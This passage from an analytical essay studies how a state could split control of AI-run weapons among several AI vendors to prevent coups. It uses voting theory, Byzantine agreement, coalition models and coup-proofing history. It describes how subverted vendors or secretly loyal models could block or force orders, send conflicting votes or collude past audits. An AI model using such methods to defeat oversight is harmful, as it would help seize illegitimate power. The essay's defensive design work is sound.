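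Deadlock also favours whoever is already in office. A president who cancels an election may need the army only to stay in its barracks. If a court orders his removal and one of the two vendors is loyal to him, that vendor's refusal protects him. The court's approval could replace the missing one at the lock, but the weapons that the loyal vendor's models control would still not be available to enforce the ruling. If those weapons are half the force, the honest vendor's half has to enforce the ruling against a force of equal size. With a third vendor of equal size, also honest and willing to act, the force enforcing the ruling would be twice as large as the loyal vendor's.

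## Three vendors and majority votes

With three vendors, the state can replace the concurrence rule with a majority rule, under which an order takes effect if at least two of the three vendors' systems accept it. No single vendor can then push an order through or block one if the other two agree. Engineers have used majority voting for decades to get reliable results from unreliable machines, and much of what they learned about its weaknesses also applies to vendors.

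### Two out of three

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed giving the same information to three identical machines and using whichever answer at least two of them produce. Suppose each machine errs with probability *η*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines err, which has a probability of 3*η*²(1 − *η*), or if all three do, which has a probability of *η*³. Adding the two gives:

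chance of a wrong majority = 3*η*² − 2*η*³

With the illustrative 5% error rates, this comes to 0.725%. That is both the chance that an unlawful order succeeds because at least two vendors wrongly accept it and the chance that a lawful order fails because at least two wrongly refuse it. Three is the smallest number of vendors that lowers both risks, since adding a second vendor lowers one only by raising the other. Like the earlier figures, this one assumes that the vendors err independently.

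*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, by Lyons and Vanderkulk of IBM (1962), applied the idea to computers that nobody could repair while they were running, such as those in spacecraft. They pointed out that voting helps only if each part is right more than half the time, and that it helps good parts far more than bad ones. A two-out-of-three vote cuts a 5% error rate to about 0.7% but a 30% error rate only to 21.6%, so a state can't make up for three poor vendors by letting them vote.

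They also found that the timing of votes matters. If a computer has a 37% chance of finishing its job without a failure, building three copies and comparing only the final results lowers the chance of success to 31%, according to the formula. Dividing each copy into 60 modules and voting after each module raises it to 95%. Similarly, a state could have its vendors vote on each major step of an operation, such as leaving barracks, entering a city and opening fire. That would catch some mistakes before they built up, although each vote would also be another chance to block a lawful operation.

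In a design guide, NASA described triple redundancy as a popular scheme for spacecraft computers. According to a University of Utah lecture, three processors vote on how to move a Boeing 777's control surfaces, and their hardware and software differ to make shared faults less likely. Sklaroff explained in a 1976 IBM paper that the Space Shuttle's designers had to use standard computers, so they compared the computers' outputs instead of building special checking circuits into them. A government could do the same with commercial AI models, since comparing their votes doesn't require access to their inner workings.

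### Larger majorities

Under a voting rule, *n* vendors vote and an order needs *k* acceptances. Plotters must subvert *k* vendors to force an order through and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. The table compares three rules at the 5% error rates. Its last two columns give the risks when one vendor is subverted and always votes the wrong way, while each of the others still errs 5% of the time.

| Acceptances needed | Unlawful order carried out | Lawful order blocked | Unlawful order carried out, one vendor subverted | Lawful order blocked, one vendor subverted |
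|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.725% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Requiring three of four vendors to agree, instead of two of three, makes an unlawful order about fifteen times less likely to succeed but roughly doubles the share of lawful orders that fail. Three of four therefore suits orders where acting wrongly does much more harm than failing to act. Three of five lowers both risks compared with two of three, but the state has to find five capable vendors instead of three.

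The last two columns are less reassuring. If two of three vendors must accept an order, a plotter who controls one vendor needs only one of the other two to misjudge it, and the chance of that is 9.75%. One honest vendor working alone would be safer, at 5%. With four vendors, no voting rule keeps both risks below 5% once one vendor is subverted. Five vendors can do so if three must accept the order.

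Plotters can also try more than once. If a leader submits a hundred versions of an unlawful order and the vendors judge each one afresh, the chance that at least one gets through is about 52% when two of three vendors must approve it and 11% when three of five must. Real attempts would not be independent, but a leader who learns from each refusal might have better odds than these. The state could prevent repeated attempts by treating a refusal as final until a court has reviewed it.

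### Who counts the votes

Somebody has to count. Von Neumann noted that a machine's output comes from one last component, so the machine as a whole can't be more reliable than that component. If the counter reports the wrong result with probability *ε*, the error rate becomes:

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If three vendors each err 5% of the time and the counter errs 1% of the time, the result is wrong 1.7% of the time, mostly because of the counter. If the counter errs more than about 4.3% of the time, the state would do better with a single vendor and no vote. A subverted counter is worse, because whoever controls it can approve any order.

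The counter, though, only has to check who sent each vote and whether enough of them are acceptances, so it can be a small program or chip that engineers can inspect completely. Nobody can inspect a frontier AI model that thoroughly. Lyons and Vanderkulk also recommended using three voting circuits instead of one, so that the computer would keep working if one circuit failed. An army could go further and put a counter in the lock on every weapon. One broken lock would then affect only one weapon, but a manufacturer that hid the same back door in all the locks could still unlock every weapon.

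Suppose everyone can trust the vote counter. To stop *m* subverted vendors from forcing an order through, the rule must require at least *m* + 1 vendors to accept it. To stop them from blocking an order, there must be enough honest vendors to reach that threshold alone. The state therefore needs at least 2*m* + 1 vendors, which is three for one subverted vendor and five for two. This assumes that the honest vendors judge orders correctly. The number doesn't depend on how much of the force each vendor supplies, provided the robots wait for the result of the vote. A vendor that supplies 60% of the robots still has one vote.

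### Voting without a trusted counter

The state may have nobody suitable to count the votes. If the defence ministry counts them, for example, a head of state attempting an executive coup may control the count. The vendors' systems could instead send their votes to one another and each count them separately. But then a subverted vendor's system can send one recipient a vote to accept an order and another a vote to refuse it.

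Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this difficulty in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their story, generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. If messages are unsigned, a traitor can alter them when passing them on, and the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Reaching agreement despite *m* traitors therefore takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so three generals are too few if even one is a traitor.

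Three vendors run into the same problem. Suppose vendor A announces its vote to vendors B and C, which can then compare what they heard. A sound procedure must ensure that all honest recipients record the same vote for A, whether or not A is honest, and that if A is honest, they record the vote it sent.

First, suppose A is honest and sends "accept" to B and C, but C is subverted and tells B that A sent "refuse". B has received "accept" from A and a report of "refuse" from C. Because A is honest, B must record "accept".

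Now suppose A is the subverted one. It sends "accept" to B and "refuse" to C, and C passes on what it received. B again receives "accept" from A and a report of "refuse" from C, so it can't distinguish this from the first situation and must again record "accept".

A told C "refuse", but B reports that A said "accept". C likewise cannot rule out that A is honest and B is lying, so it must record "refuse". B and C are both honest but have recorded different votes for A, which breaks the second requirement.

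Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that three parties cannot solve the problem even with unlimited rounds of messages. The result extends to larger groups. If six vendors had a procedure that worked despite two subverted ones, three vendors could run it by each playing the part of two of the six. The procedure would then work for three vendors despite one subverted vendor, which is impossible.

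In a security force, A could use a double message to start a fight between two honest vendors without using any force itself. Suppose B honestly accepts an order to enter the capital, C honestly refuses it, and A tells B that it accepts and C that it refuses. B counts two votes to one in favour and sends its robots in. C counts two to one against and sees B's robots carrying out what looks like a coup. A's double message would change nothing if B and C agreed about the order, since the two of them would form a majority, but a plotter could choose a borderline order on which they were likely to disagree.

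A fourth vendor solves the problem. A sends its vote to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each accepts the majority of its three reports. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each still have two true reports and one false one. If A is the subverted vendor, B, C and D all relay honestly, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same conclusion, recording a refusal if there is no majority. Repeating this for each vendor's vote gives every honest system the same list of votes to count.

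The procedure needs seven vendors and three rounds to withstand two subverted vendors. The last round requires up to 120 messages per vote, compared with 6 when there are four vendors. Computers can easily send that many, but each round adds delay. The state also has to decide beforehand how many subverted vendors it wants to be able to withstand. If two of its four vendors are subverted, the guarantee no longer applies.

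### What signatures change

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and that anyone can check. If every vote carries one, C can no longer forge a refusal from an honest A. If A signs both an acceptance and a refusal, B and C can exchange the signed copies, see that A contradicted itself and ignore its vote. Lamport and colleagues show that the honest parties can then agree on what each party said, however many parties are dishonest. The honest vendors must still outnumber the subverted ones to win the vote, so the state needs 2*m* + 1 vendors, as it would with a trusted counter.

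Signatures work only while honest vendors keep their keys secret, because a plotter who stole an honest vendor's key could vote in its name. Each order also needs its own number. Otherwise, someone could bring tanks into the capital by reusing the signed approval for last year's parade.

Messages also have to arrive by a known deadline, which requires synchronised clocks. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe a widely taught protocol that uses signatures but assumes an attacker can delay messages. It needs 3*m* + 1 members, and each decision waits for 2*m* + 1 matching replies. With four vendors, the others can't wait indefinitely for one that has gone silent, so they must be able to proceed on three replies. The silent vendor may be honest but jammed, and one of the three replies may then come from the subverted vendor, but the other two are honest. With three vendors,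 they would have to proceed on two replies, and if one were dishonest, the other couldn't outvote it.

| How the vendors vote | Vendors needed to survive one subverted vendor | Vendors needed to survive two |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted counter | 3 | 5 |
| No trusted counter, unsigned messages | 4 | 7 |
| No trusted counter, signed messages that arrive by a deadline | 3 | 5 |
| No trusted counter, signed messages that an attacker can delay indefinitely | 4 | 7 |

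Some aircraft engineers took years to learn of the problem. In a later comment on the 1980 paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. A former Boeing employee told him that he had come across the work in 1986 and that this led the company's passenger-plane designers to take account of it. Those working on military aircraft and the space station still didn't understand the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A defence ministry that simply orders "two-out-of-three voting" could make the same mistake.

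### Can AI systems hold the vote themselves?

These proofs are about programs that follow a fixed procedure. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models could reach agreement by discussion. Each model started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No model had any reason to prefer one number to another. Even with no traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Merely warning the larger of the two models tested that there might be traitors reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

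When the researchers added traitors to a group of eight honest models, the discussion mostly stalled, and the group rarely settled on an invalid number. In a security force, that would mean deadlock more often than a takeover by the traitors. Both models tested were small and from the same family, so frontier models from different companies may do much better.

Other experiments were more encouraging. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of seven AI agents answering maths questions often did better than the one-third limit suggests, in some cases with six malicious members. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which concern what a group can guarantee against any possible behaviour. An honest agent can also check a maths answer for itself, but it may have no comparable way to check whether an emergency decree is constitutional.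 *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) introduces a method that withstood attacks that defeated earlier methods. It relies on each agent's ability to recognise a good answer, and was tested only on groups of seven and nine facing one kind of attack.

A safer design uses AI models only to judge the order and leaves the exchange of votes to ordinary software. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the classical procedures require the honest parties to agree on identical values, which free-text answers from AI models don't provide. Each vendor should therefore vote yes or no on a numbered order exactly as written. All the vendors also need to see the same order and evidence, or honest systems could vote differently because someone had shown them different documents.

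The number of agents needed also depends on whether the designers expect mistakes or sabotage. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a voting system for business tasks that uses 2*m* + 1 agents rather than 3*m* + 1 because it treats model errors as non-malicious. That assumption is reasonable for processing invoices, but not for an army choosing vendors to protect against a coup.

### Which orders can wait for a vote

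A majority vote, like a concurrence rule, restrains only systems that cannot act without it. If vendor A's models control a third of the armed robots and no independent lock controls their ammunition, losing the vote won't stop them, and the outcome again depends on force. Under the crude model of resistance, three equal vendors are safe from one subverted vendor only if more than half of the honest force resists. A signed two-to-one refusal could help by giving the honest systems a common reason to resist, but a lock would be more dependable.

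Even then, the lock checks the votes only when it releases the weapons. Robots that leave their depot armed for an approved exercise could turn towards parliament an hour later. Each approval should therefore cover a particular area and expire after a set time, and the lock should disable any weapon that leaves that area.

Deployment in the capital and changes of command can usually wait for a vote. A change of command is at least as dangerous as a deployment because it determines whose orders the systems will consider next. The existing chain of command should stay in force until the vendors have voted. If a foreign attack might kill the head of state, the vendors can approve the legal line of succession in advance.

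An order to stand down can be what a plotter needs, since small coups succeed when the rest of the army stays out of the way. So an order that confines every other garrison to barracks should need the same majority as an order to march.

Missile defence leaves no time for a fresh debate about each incoming missile. The voting itself may be fast enough, since Lamport and colleagues gave missile defence as one use for redundant computers, and a US missile-defence command helped pay for their research. If each round takes half a second, including the allowance for clock errors, four vendors can exchange their votes in a second. Judging whether an order is lawful takes longer, especially if the vendors disagree or an enemy is jamming their messages.

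The vendors should therefore vote in peacetime on a standing order specifying which weapons may fire, where and at what kind of target. The defences can then act immediately, and the state doesn't have to let a single vendor approve urgent defence, as it might have to with only two vendors.

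## Which coalitions of vendors would hold together

The calculations for majority votes assume that each vendor's leaders decide separately. If the chief executives of two out of three companies make a deal, they can outvote and overpower the third. But the stronger of the two can then turn on the weaker, and if the weaker company's leaders foresee that, they will refuse the deal. A plot is therefore easier to form if its members would still be safe from one another after it succeeded.

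### Rulers who cannot make binding promises

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; later version published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*) models which coalitions hold together among rulers such as juntas and councils. Each member of the ruling group has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Someone proposes a smaller group. If the members who accept hold more than half of the current group's power, they expel everyone else for good. The survivors can then do the same to one another. When the expulsions stop, those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power.

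In this model, no one can make binding promises. All the members look ahead, and each wants above all to avoid expulsion. Among the groups that would include them, they prefer the one with the least total power, because it gives them the largest share of the spoils. When the model is applied to AI vendors, a member is whoever controls a company's systems, and a member's power is what those systems could do in a fight.

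A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup can profitably and stably expel the other members. In the model, this means that no smaller group within it both holds more than half its power and is itself self-enforcing. The definition is recursive, so coalitions can be checked in order of size, starting with a single ruler, who has nobody to expel and is therefore always self-enforcing.

A coalition of two vendors with unequal power is not self-enforcing. If vendor A has a power of 3 and vendor B has a power of 4, B holds more than half of the total of 7 and expels A.

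Now suppose there is a third vendor, C, with a power of 5. The total is 12, so any two of the three hold more than half and could expel the third. If B invited A to join against C, A's share of the spoils would rise from 3/12 to 3/7, but B would then expel A. So A refuses B, and it refuses C for the same reason. B also refuses to join C, because C is stronger and would then expel B. No pair can form, so all three stay.

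If C's power is 8 instead of 5, the total is 15 and C holds more than half. C then expels A and B and rules alone. A coalition of three unequal members is therefore self-enforcing as long as none holds more than half the power.

With four members, the fear that protects a group of three no longer protects everyone. Suppose their powers are 9, 10, 11 and 12, a total of 42. The three weakest hold 30, well over half, and can expel the strongest. None of the three would then hold more than half of the remaining power, so they would be safe from one another. The member with 9 gains because its share rises from 21% to 30%. The strongest could offer that member an even larger share to change sides, but nobody would have reason to believe the offer.

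### Why the stable numbers are 1, 3, 7 and 15

When members have nearly equal power, the size of a coalition determines whether it is stable. A single member is stable, but a pair is not, because the slightly stronger member expels the other. A group of three is stable because no member has more than half the power alone, and any two who expelled the third would be left as an unstable pair. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because each contains a stable group of three with more than half the power. In a group of six, the three strongest have only just over half, which is enough to expel the rest.

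Seven members stay together because three out of seven is less than half, and groups of four, five or six would break up again. Each stable number is one more than twice the previous one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ᵏ − 1.

The sequence depends on how much of the power a group needs to expel the rest. If defenders have an advantage, so that the group needs more than two-thirds, the stable numbers become 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11.

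| Near-equal vendors at the start | Vendors left if expulsion takes more than half the power | Vendors left if it takes more than two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

Three vendors are therefore stable under only one of the two assumptions. Seven are stable under both, but few states could find seven capable vendors. In the model, everyone outside a plot opposes it. If the rest of the force instead stands aside and the seizure threshold is a fifth, any one of three equal vendors could expel the other two on its own, and fear of a partner would no longer protect anyone.

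Stability also depends on whether the vendors are exactly equal. If three vendors each have a third of the power, any two can expel the third and then be safe from each other, since neither holds more than half. With a simple majority, the stable numbers for exactly equal members are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A state could write exact thirds into its contracts, but it could not keep the companies' models exactly equal in ability. After two vendors expelled the third, an upgrade to either one's model could give it more than half the power and let it expel the other.

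Very unequal groups can also last. For example, four vendors with 48%, 30%, 12% and 10% of the power form a self-enforcing group. The three smaller vendors hold 52% and could expel the largest, but the vendor with 30% would then have more than half of the remaining power and would expel the other two. In any trio that includes the largest vendor, that vendor would have more than half of the trio's power. This arrangement is a poor target for a buyer, because the largest vendor needs only slightly more power to rule alone.

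### What a fourth vendor adds

If all the vendors' leaders want power and a simple majority can expel a vendor, a fourth near-equal vendor adds no stability, because the other three can expel it and leave the state with three.

Real companies will not all want power, so the effect of adding a fourth vendor depends on who controls it. Suppose a state has three near-equal vendors, A, B and C. A and B are willing to join a plot, but C is not. A and B could overpower C, but the weaker of the two refuses because it expects to be overpowered next. If the state adds a vendor D whose leaders are also willing, the plot becomes possible, because A, B and D hold about three-quarters of the power and would be safe from one another afterwards. If D's leaders are unwilling, A and B hold only about half the power, and the weaker of them still has reason to refuse.

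A stable group of vendors could still threaten the government. The model includes no parliament or public, and whichever group lasts is the one that rules. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. If the leaders of all three vendors take power together, the same fear that stops any two from expelling the third will help keep all three in office. A three-vendor arrangement is therefore better protected against a plot by two vendors than against a plot by all three.

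### What balance-of-power models add

States also have no court to enforce their promises, and international relations scholars have long argued over how many great powers make a stable system. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled states that take turns to act, each knowing what the others have done. He found that systems of two to five states can all be stable when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number.

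The two models agree on three members, which is encouraging, but they disagree about four and five near-equal members. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an expelled member's power disappears, so an expulsion doesn't change the balance among those who remain. In Wagner's model, the attackers absorb what the victim had.

Suppose A has 40% of all resources, B has 35% and C has 25%, and A and B attack C. If C directs its forces against B, A can take C's resources unopposed. Once A has taken more than 10 of C's 25 points, it holds over half of all resources and can defeat B, so B has a reason to stop the attack before then. Wagner argues that victims often keep their independence because attackers cannot prevent one another from taking too much. In his model, how much a victim keeps depends on how quickly an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the others take to redirect theirs.

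*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Niou and Ordeshook developed another way for a victim to save itself, which Wagner discusses. C could immediately give A 10 points, leaving A with 50%, B with 35% and C with 15%. A could not then defeat B and C together, and they could not defeat A. C would lose 10 points instead of all 25.

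Wagner replies that this works only if B cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If B can make a counter-offer, B and C both do better by joining forces against A when A tries to accept. His disagreement with Niou and Ordeshook is therefore partly about timing. Transferring territory takes time and is hard to hide, but an AI company could hand over control codes or a copy of its model in minutes, perhaps without its rivals noticing, so the transfer is more plausible among vendors than among states.

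The transfer would be a poor outcome for the buyer because one of the three vendors would control half the force. The balance-of-power literature would still call the result stable, since all three vendors would survive and it defines a stable system as one whose participants all survive (Van Belle 1998, *Balance of Power and System Stability*). Survival also doesn't require peace. A country can accept a world in which great powers sometimes fight and none disappears, but it cannot accept fighting among the suppliers of its own army. Wagner found that at least one distribution of power in each type of system produces both survival and peace, and that the more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal.

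Which model applies depends partly on engineering. If one vendor's software can take over another's robots, the winners gain the losers' power, as in Wagner's model, but if captured robots are useless without their maker's software, that power disappears, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Easily captured robots might make plotters more wary of their partners, but the help they would give a hacker is far more certain, so a state should make its robots hard to capture.

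### One dominant vendor

In both theories, a strong member can have trouble finding partners. Ke, Morath and colleagues tested this in *Too Big to Prevail* (2021) with 240 participants at Wuhan University. In each group of four, one strong player had either seven or nine votes and the other three had four each. Players who together held more than half the votes could form a coalition and win a prize. The strong player needed only one partner, while the weak players could win without the strong one only if all three joined together.

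In one version, the players made a binding agreement on how to split the prize when they formed the coalition. In another, they formed the coalition first and negotiated the split afterwards, and members with more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes could decide it. A strong player with seven votes had only 64% of the votes in a coalition with a four-vote partner, so it needed the partner's consent. With nine votes, it had 69% and could take the whole prize.

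Two extra votes hurt strong players when the prize was divided only after a coalition had formed. Strong players with seven votes were in the winning coalition 93% of the time and received an average of 47% of the prize. Those with nine votes were in it 49% of the time and received an average of 32%. With binding agreements this disadvantage disappeared, and strong players with nine votes were in about 95% of winning coalitions.

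Letting players exchange promises before forming a coalition did not help strong players with nine votes. These players broke more than half of their specific offers by proposing a less generous split once the coalition had formed.

A dominant vendor might therefore find it hard to recruit a partner for a coup, and its smaller rivals would have a reason to combine against it. But this protection was unreliable in the experiment. When the split came later, 37% of the coalitions that formed paired a nine-vote player with one weak player. The weak players in those pairs received 26% of the prize on average, less than the 33% they would have had by joining the other two weak players. Some strong players were generous, since only 43% of them offered their partner nothing. People planning a coup might choose more carefully than participants playing for small sums of money, but a state would be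 unwise to rely on a safeguard that failed more than a third of the time.

Companies that fear looking too strong may also mislead the buyer about how power is divided. In the example with powers of 9, 10, 11 and 12, the others expel the strongest member, so each company has a reason to understate what its systems can do.

### How well vendors fit the assumptions

The arithmetic assumes that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Two vendors whose robots cannot share targets or communications may be weaker together than that sum. Counting robots can also greatly understate a vendor's strength if that vendor runs the others' communications or can hack their systems. A balance that looks like 3, 4 and 5 when the buyer counts robots could be 3, 4 and 8 in actual strength.

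Expelling a vendor is also harder than in the model. In peacetime only the state can end a contract, so vendors would need force, sabotage or influence over the state to remove a rival. For example, two vendors could jointly report that a third's models were unsafe. The warning might be true, but the state should have someone with no stake in the contract check it.

An expelled company may also survive. It could keep its engineers, its civilian customers and copies of its models, and it might help a foreign government or a later counter-coup. Fear of its return could hold two partners together longer than the model predicts. Sudan's generals, who feared civilian politicians, stayed partners for eighteen months.

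Changes in capability are a more serious difficulty, because the model assumes that power is fixed. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest vendor takes control if its power grows by more than 40% while the others' power stays the same. A vendor that starts with about a third of the total power would have to roughly double its own to take control. Among seven near-equal vendors, three can form a stable coalition and expel the other four if each of the three becomes more than a third stronger. A balance among seven vendors may therefore be easier to upset than one among three, even though both are stable at the start.

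Even the expectation of a change in power may be enough to upset the balance. Suppose A, with a power of 3, has refused to join B, with 4, because B would expel it afterwards. If A learns that C's power is about to rise from 5 to 8, more than A and B have combined, it faces expulsion whether it joins B or not. A may then join B because B might treat it better than C would. The state could reduce this danger by staggering upgrades, testing new models before they control weapons, and delaying a leading vendor's next release until its rivals have caught up. These delays would weaken the army against foreign enemies, so the state may abandon them in an arms race.

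### Whether partners could bind themselves

Whether vendors can make enforceable promises matters more than any other assumption. If A and B, with powers of 3 and 4, could sign an enforceable agreement to divide power permanently, A would have no reason to fear B and they could expel C. Wagner similarly concludes that a greater ability among states to make binding agreements may reduce stability. He criticises the political scientist William Riker's earlier theory of coalitions for assuming that such agreements are enforceable.

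No court would enforce a contract to share the proceeds of a coup, and after a successful coup the winners would control the courts anyway. But companies have other ways to commit to a partnership. If each owned a large part of the other, either would lose some of its own wealth by destroying its partner. They could build weapons that need keys from both companies, so that neither could fight alone. Companies that deal with each other for years may also keep informal bargains because each expects the other to retaliate if it cheats, which is how sellers sometimes collude to keep prices high.

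AI might make commitment easier than it was for human plotters. A general cannot inspect a partner's intentions, but one company's engineers could examine another's models and test whether they would attack an ally. No current test could prove that a model has no secret loyalty, but testing might reassure a partner enough to go ahead. This is a problem for the mutual audits that Forethought recommends as a protection against secret loyalties, because dishonest vendors could use the same access to verify a bargain with each other.

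The state can still use audits if it controls them. It could choose which vendors audit each other, change the pairings without notice and send every result to all the vendors and a court. It should also forbid vendors to own shares in one another or install joint locks of their own, and it should treat any private exchange of access to military models as seriously as a proposed merger.

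## What rival guard units show about numbers

When rulers split their troops among rival guards, some of those troops acted out of resentment or would not fire on fellow soldiers, whereas coalition models assume that leaders calculate. Political scientists studying this history have found fairly good evidence that a counterweight helps to defeat coups, but much weaker evidence that any particular number of forces is best.

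### Saddam Hussein's rings of guards

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria stayed in power. Each country had what Quinlivan calls a parallel military, a force with heavy weapons and special ties to the ruler that takes its orders outside the defence ministry's chain of command. Such a force has to engage, and perhaps defeat, disloyal troops close to the centres of government, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war against the regular army.

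In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, almost carried out a coup despite poor organisation and little political support, because the regime had no other security chief to stop him. The regime then created more agencies, and by 2002 it had five main ones (Al-Marashi 2002, *Saddam’s Security and Intelligence Network and The Iraqi Security Apparatus*). It gave them overlapping duties so that they would compete and none would become strong enough to threaten Saddam.

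The Republican Guard, the main parallel force, outgrew its original purpose. It was little more than a brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the regime at first kept it out of the war. It joined the battle for Khorramshahr that autumn, but one unit returned to protect Baghdad. By 1986 the Guard had about seven brigades. In March 1987 Saddam and his commanders reportedly discussed the danger that their defensive strategy would lose the war, and the Guard then grew to 28 brigades. Saddam's home town of Tikrit could no longer supply enough men for a force that size, so the Guard took in skilled officers and college students from many communities. It became Iraq's main attacking force, but personal ties no longer held it together. After the Gulf War of 1991 the regime reshuffled men from the surviving divisions to improve reliability and formed a Special Republican Guard, partly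 to protect itself from the ordinary one.

By Quinlivan's count, Iraq's four ground forces in the late 1990s consisted of 18 regular army divisions, six Republican Guard divisions, four Special Republican Guard brigades and two special forces brigades. If three brigades equal a division and all divisions are equally strong, the regular army had 69% of the total strength, and the effective number of forces, which adjusts for unequal shares, was about 1.9.

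The table shows who watched whom in the regime's last years, according to Al-Marashi and the final report of the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion. The group relied largely on detained officials, who often played down their own roles.

| Organisation | Main task | Who watched it | Who headed or supervised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular army | Defending the country | Military Intelligence and Military Security | Defence ministry |
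| Republican Guard | Defending the regime, including the approaches to Baghdad | Special Security officers inside its units | Qusay Hussein, Saddam's son |
| Special Republican Guard | Guarding palaces and other presidential sites | Special Security | Qusay Hussein |
| Special Security | Protecting Saddam and spying on the other agencies | Its own Security Branch, under a cousin of Qusay | Qusay Hussein |
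| General Security, General Intelligence, Military Intelligence and Military Security | Watching the public, the party, foreign enemies and the army | Special Security | Separate directors |

Special Security placed officers in the Republican Guard down to battalion level, who bypassed the unit commanders when they reported. No Guard commander could move a piece of equipment, even for repair, without Qusay's written permission. The commander of the Special Republican Guard could not enter presidential grounds without approval. Saddam kept the ordinary Guard's divisions away from Baghdad for fear that they would join a coup. The Guard was supposed to protect him from the army, but the Washington Institute judged that only Republican Guard units could realistically form the basis of a robust coup against him.

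Qusay supervised both the watchers and the forces they watched. If Qusay had turned on his father, the many agencies would have given Saddam much less protection than their number suggests. Saddam seems to have guarded against this too. The cousin who ran the Security Branch had almost constant access to him, and the Iraq Survey Group describes the branch as Saddam's window into Qusay's inner circle. A single office that audits every AI vendor would be in Qusay's position, so the state would need someone to audit that office.

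According to the group, the Special Republican Guard had never trained to suppress a coup, which qualifies Quinlivan's description of it as a protective layer. Its presence alone may have deterred plotters, but nobody found out whether it would have fought them.

### Does the number of forces matter?

Studying one regime cannot separate the effect of rival guards from that of money, terror and family ties, so political scientists have compared many countries. Jonathan Powell's *Coups and Conflict* (2012) assumes that plotters weigh the gain from a coup against their chance of success. A ruler can reduce the gain by paying soldiers well, or reduce the chance of success by dividing them among separate organisations that find it hard to plot together.

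Powell's data contain 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 removed the head of government for at least a week. He tested his theory on 151 states in two linked steps. The first estimates how likely a state is to have an attempt in a given year, and the second how likely an attempt is to succeed. Looking only at attempts that took place would be misleading, because if guards deter all but the strongest plots, the remaining attempts may succeed often and make the guards look useless. Powell concludes that several kinds of coup-proofing reduce both attempts and successes.

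His main example is Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Mobutu Sese Seko seized power there in 1965 and set out to build a modern, professional army. The following year the high command made him dismiss his prime minister, and he began to fear the army he was improving. He created new guards, brigades and security services. Zaire had been in the lowest quarter of countries by effective number of military organisations, but by 1980 it was in the 90th percentile. Mobutu ruled for more than 30 years without losing power in a coup, but dividing his forces crippled the army.

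It is harder to say whether the number of organisations made the difference. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, reports that counterbalancing and generous funding are both effective. *Coup-proofing*, a later article on measurement that shares its main title with Quinlivan's, summarises Powell's results differently. It reports that he found no significant relationship between the effective number of ground combat organisations and either coup attempts or their outcomes, but that the presence of paramilitary forces had a significant protective effect.

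The two accounts are compatible because they refer to different measures of counterbalancing. Powell found an effect when he measured whether the state has an armed counterweight outside the regular army, but no statistically significant effect when he measured how many roughly equal organisations share the force. For a buyer of AI systems, this supports having some counterweight but is little help in deciding whether three are better than two. The number may still matter, since coups are rare and the data noisy, which makes a real effect hard to detect.

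Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, started from a null result of this kind. Using data from 1975 to 1999, they found a U-shaped relationship, in which coup attempts become less likely as a country moves from one dominant military organisation towards about two equally strong ones, and more likely again beyond that point. A test for only a steady rise or fall can miss this pattern. To use invented figures, if the yearly chance of an attempt were 6% with one organisation, 4% with two and 6% with three, the best straight line through those points would be flat.

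The proposed explanation combines collective action with polarisation. In a country with only one military organisation, plotters can recruit within it. A second organisation has its own officers and interests, so a joint plot is harder to arrange and each side may prefer to let the other take the risk. Polarisation measures how far a force divides into large, opposed blocs. One common index is four times the sum of *x*²(1 − *x*), where *x* is each group's share. It equals 1 for two equal groups, 0.89 for three and 0.75 for four. With two equal organisations, each faces a single rival strong enough to block it. As the force is split among more organisations, no single rival is that strong, and a plotter may hope the others will hesitate.

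The U-shape holds for coup attempts but not for their outcomes, so it doesn't show at what number of organisations coups are most likely to fail.

### Soldiers with a reason to resist

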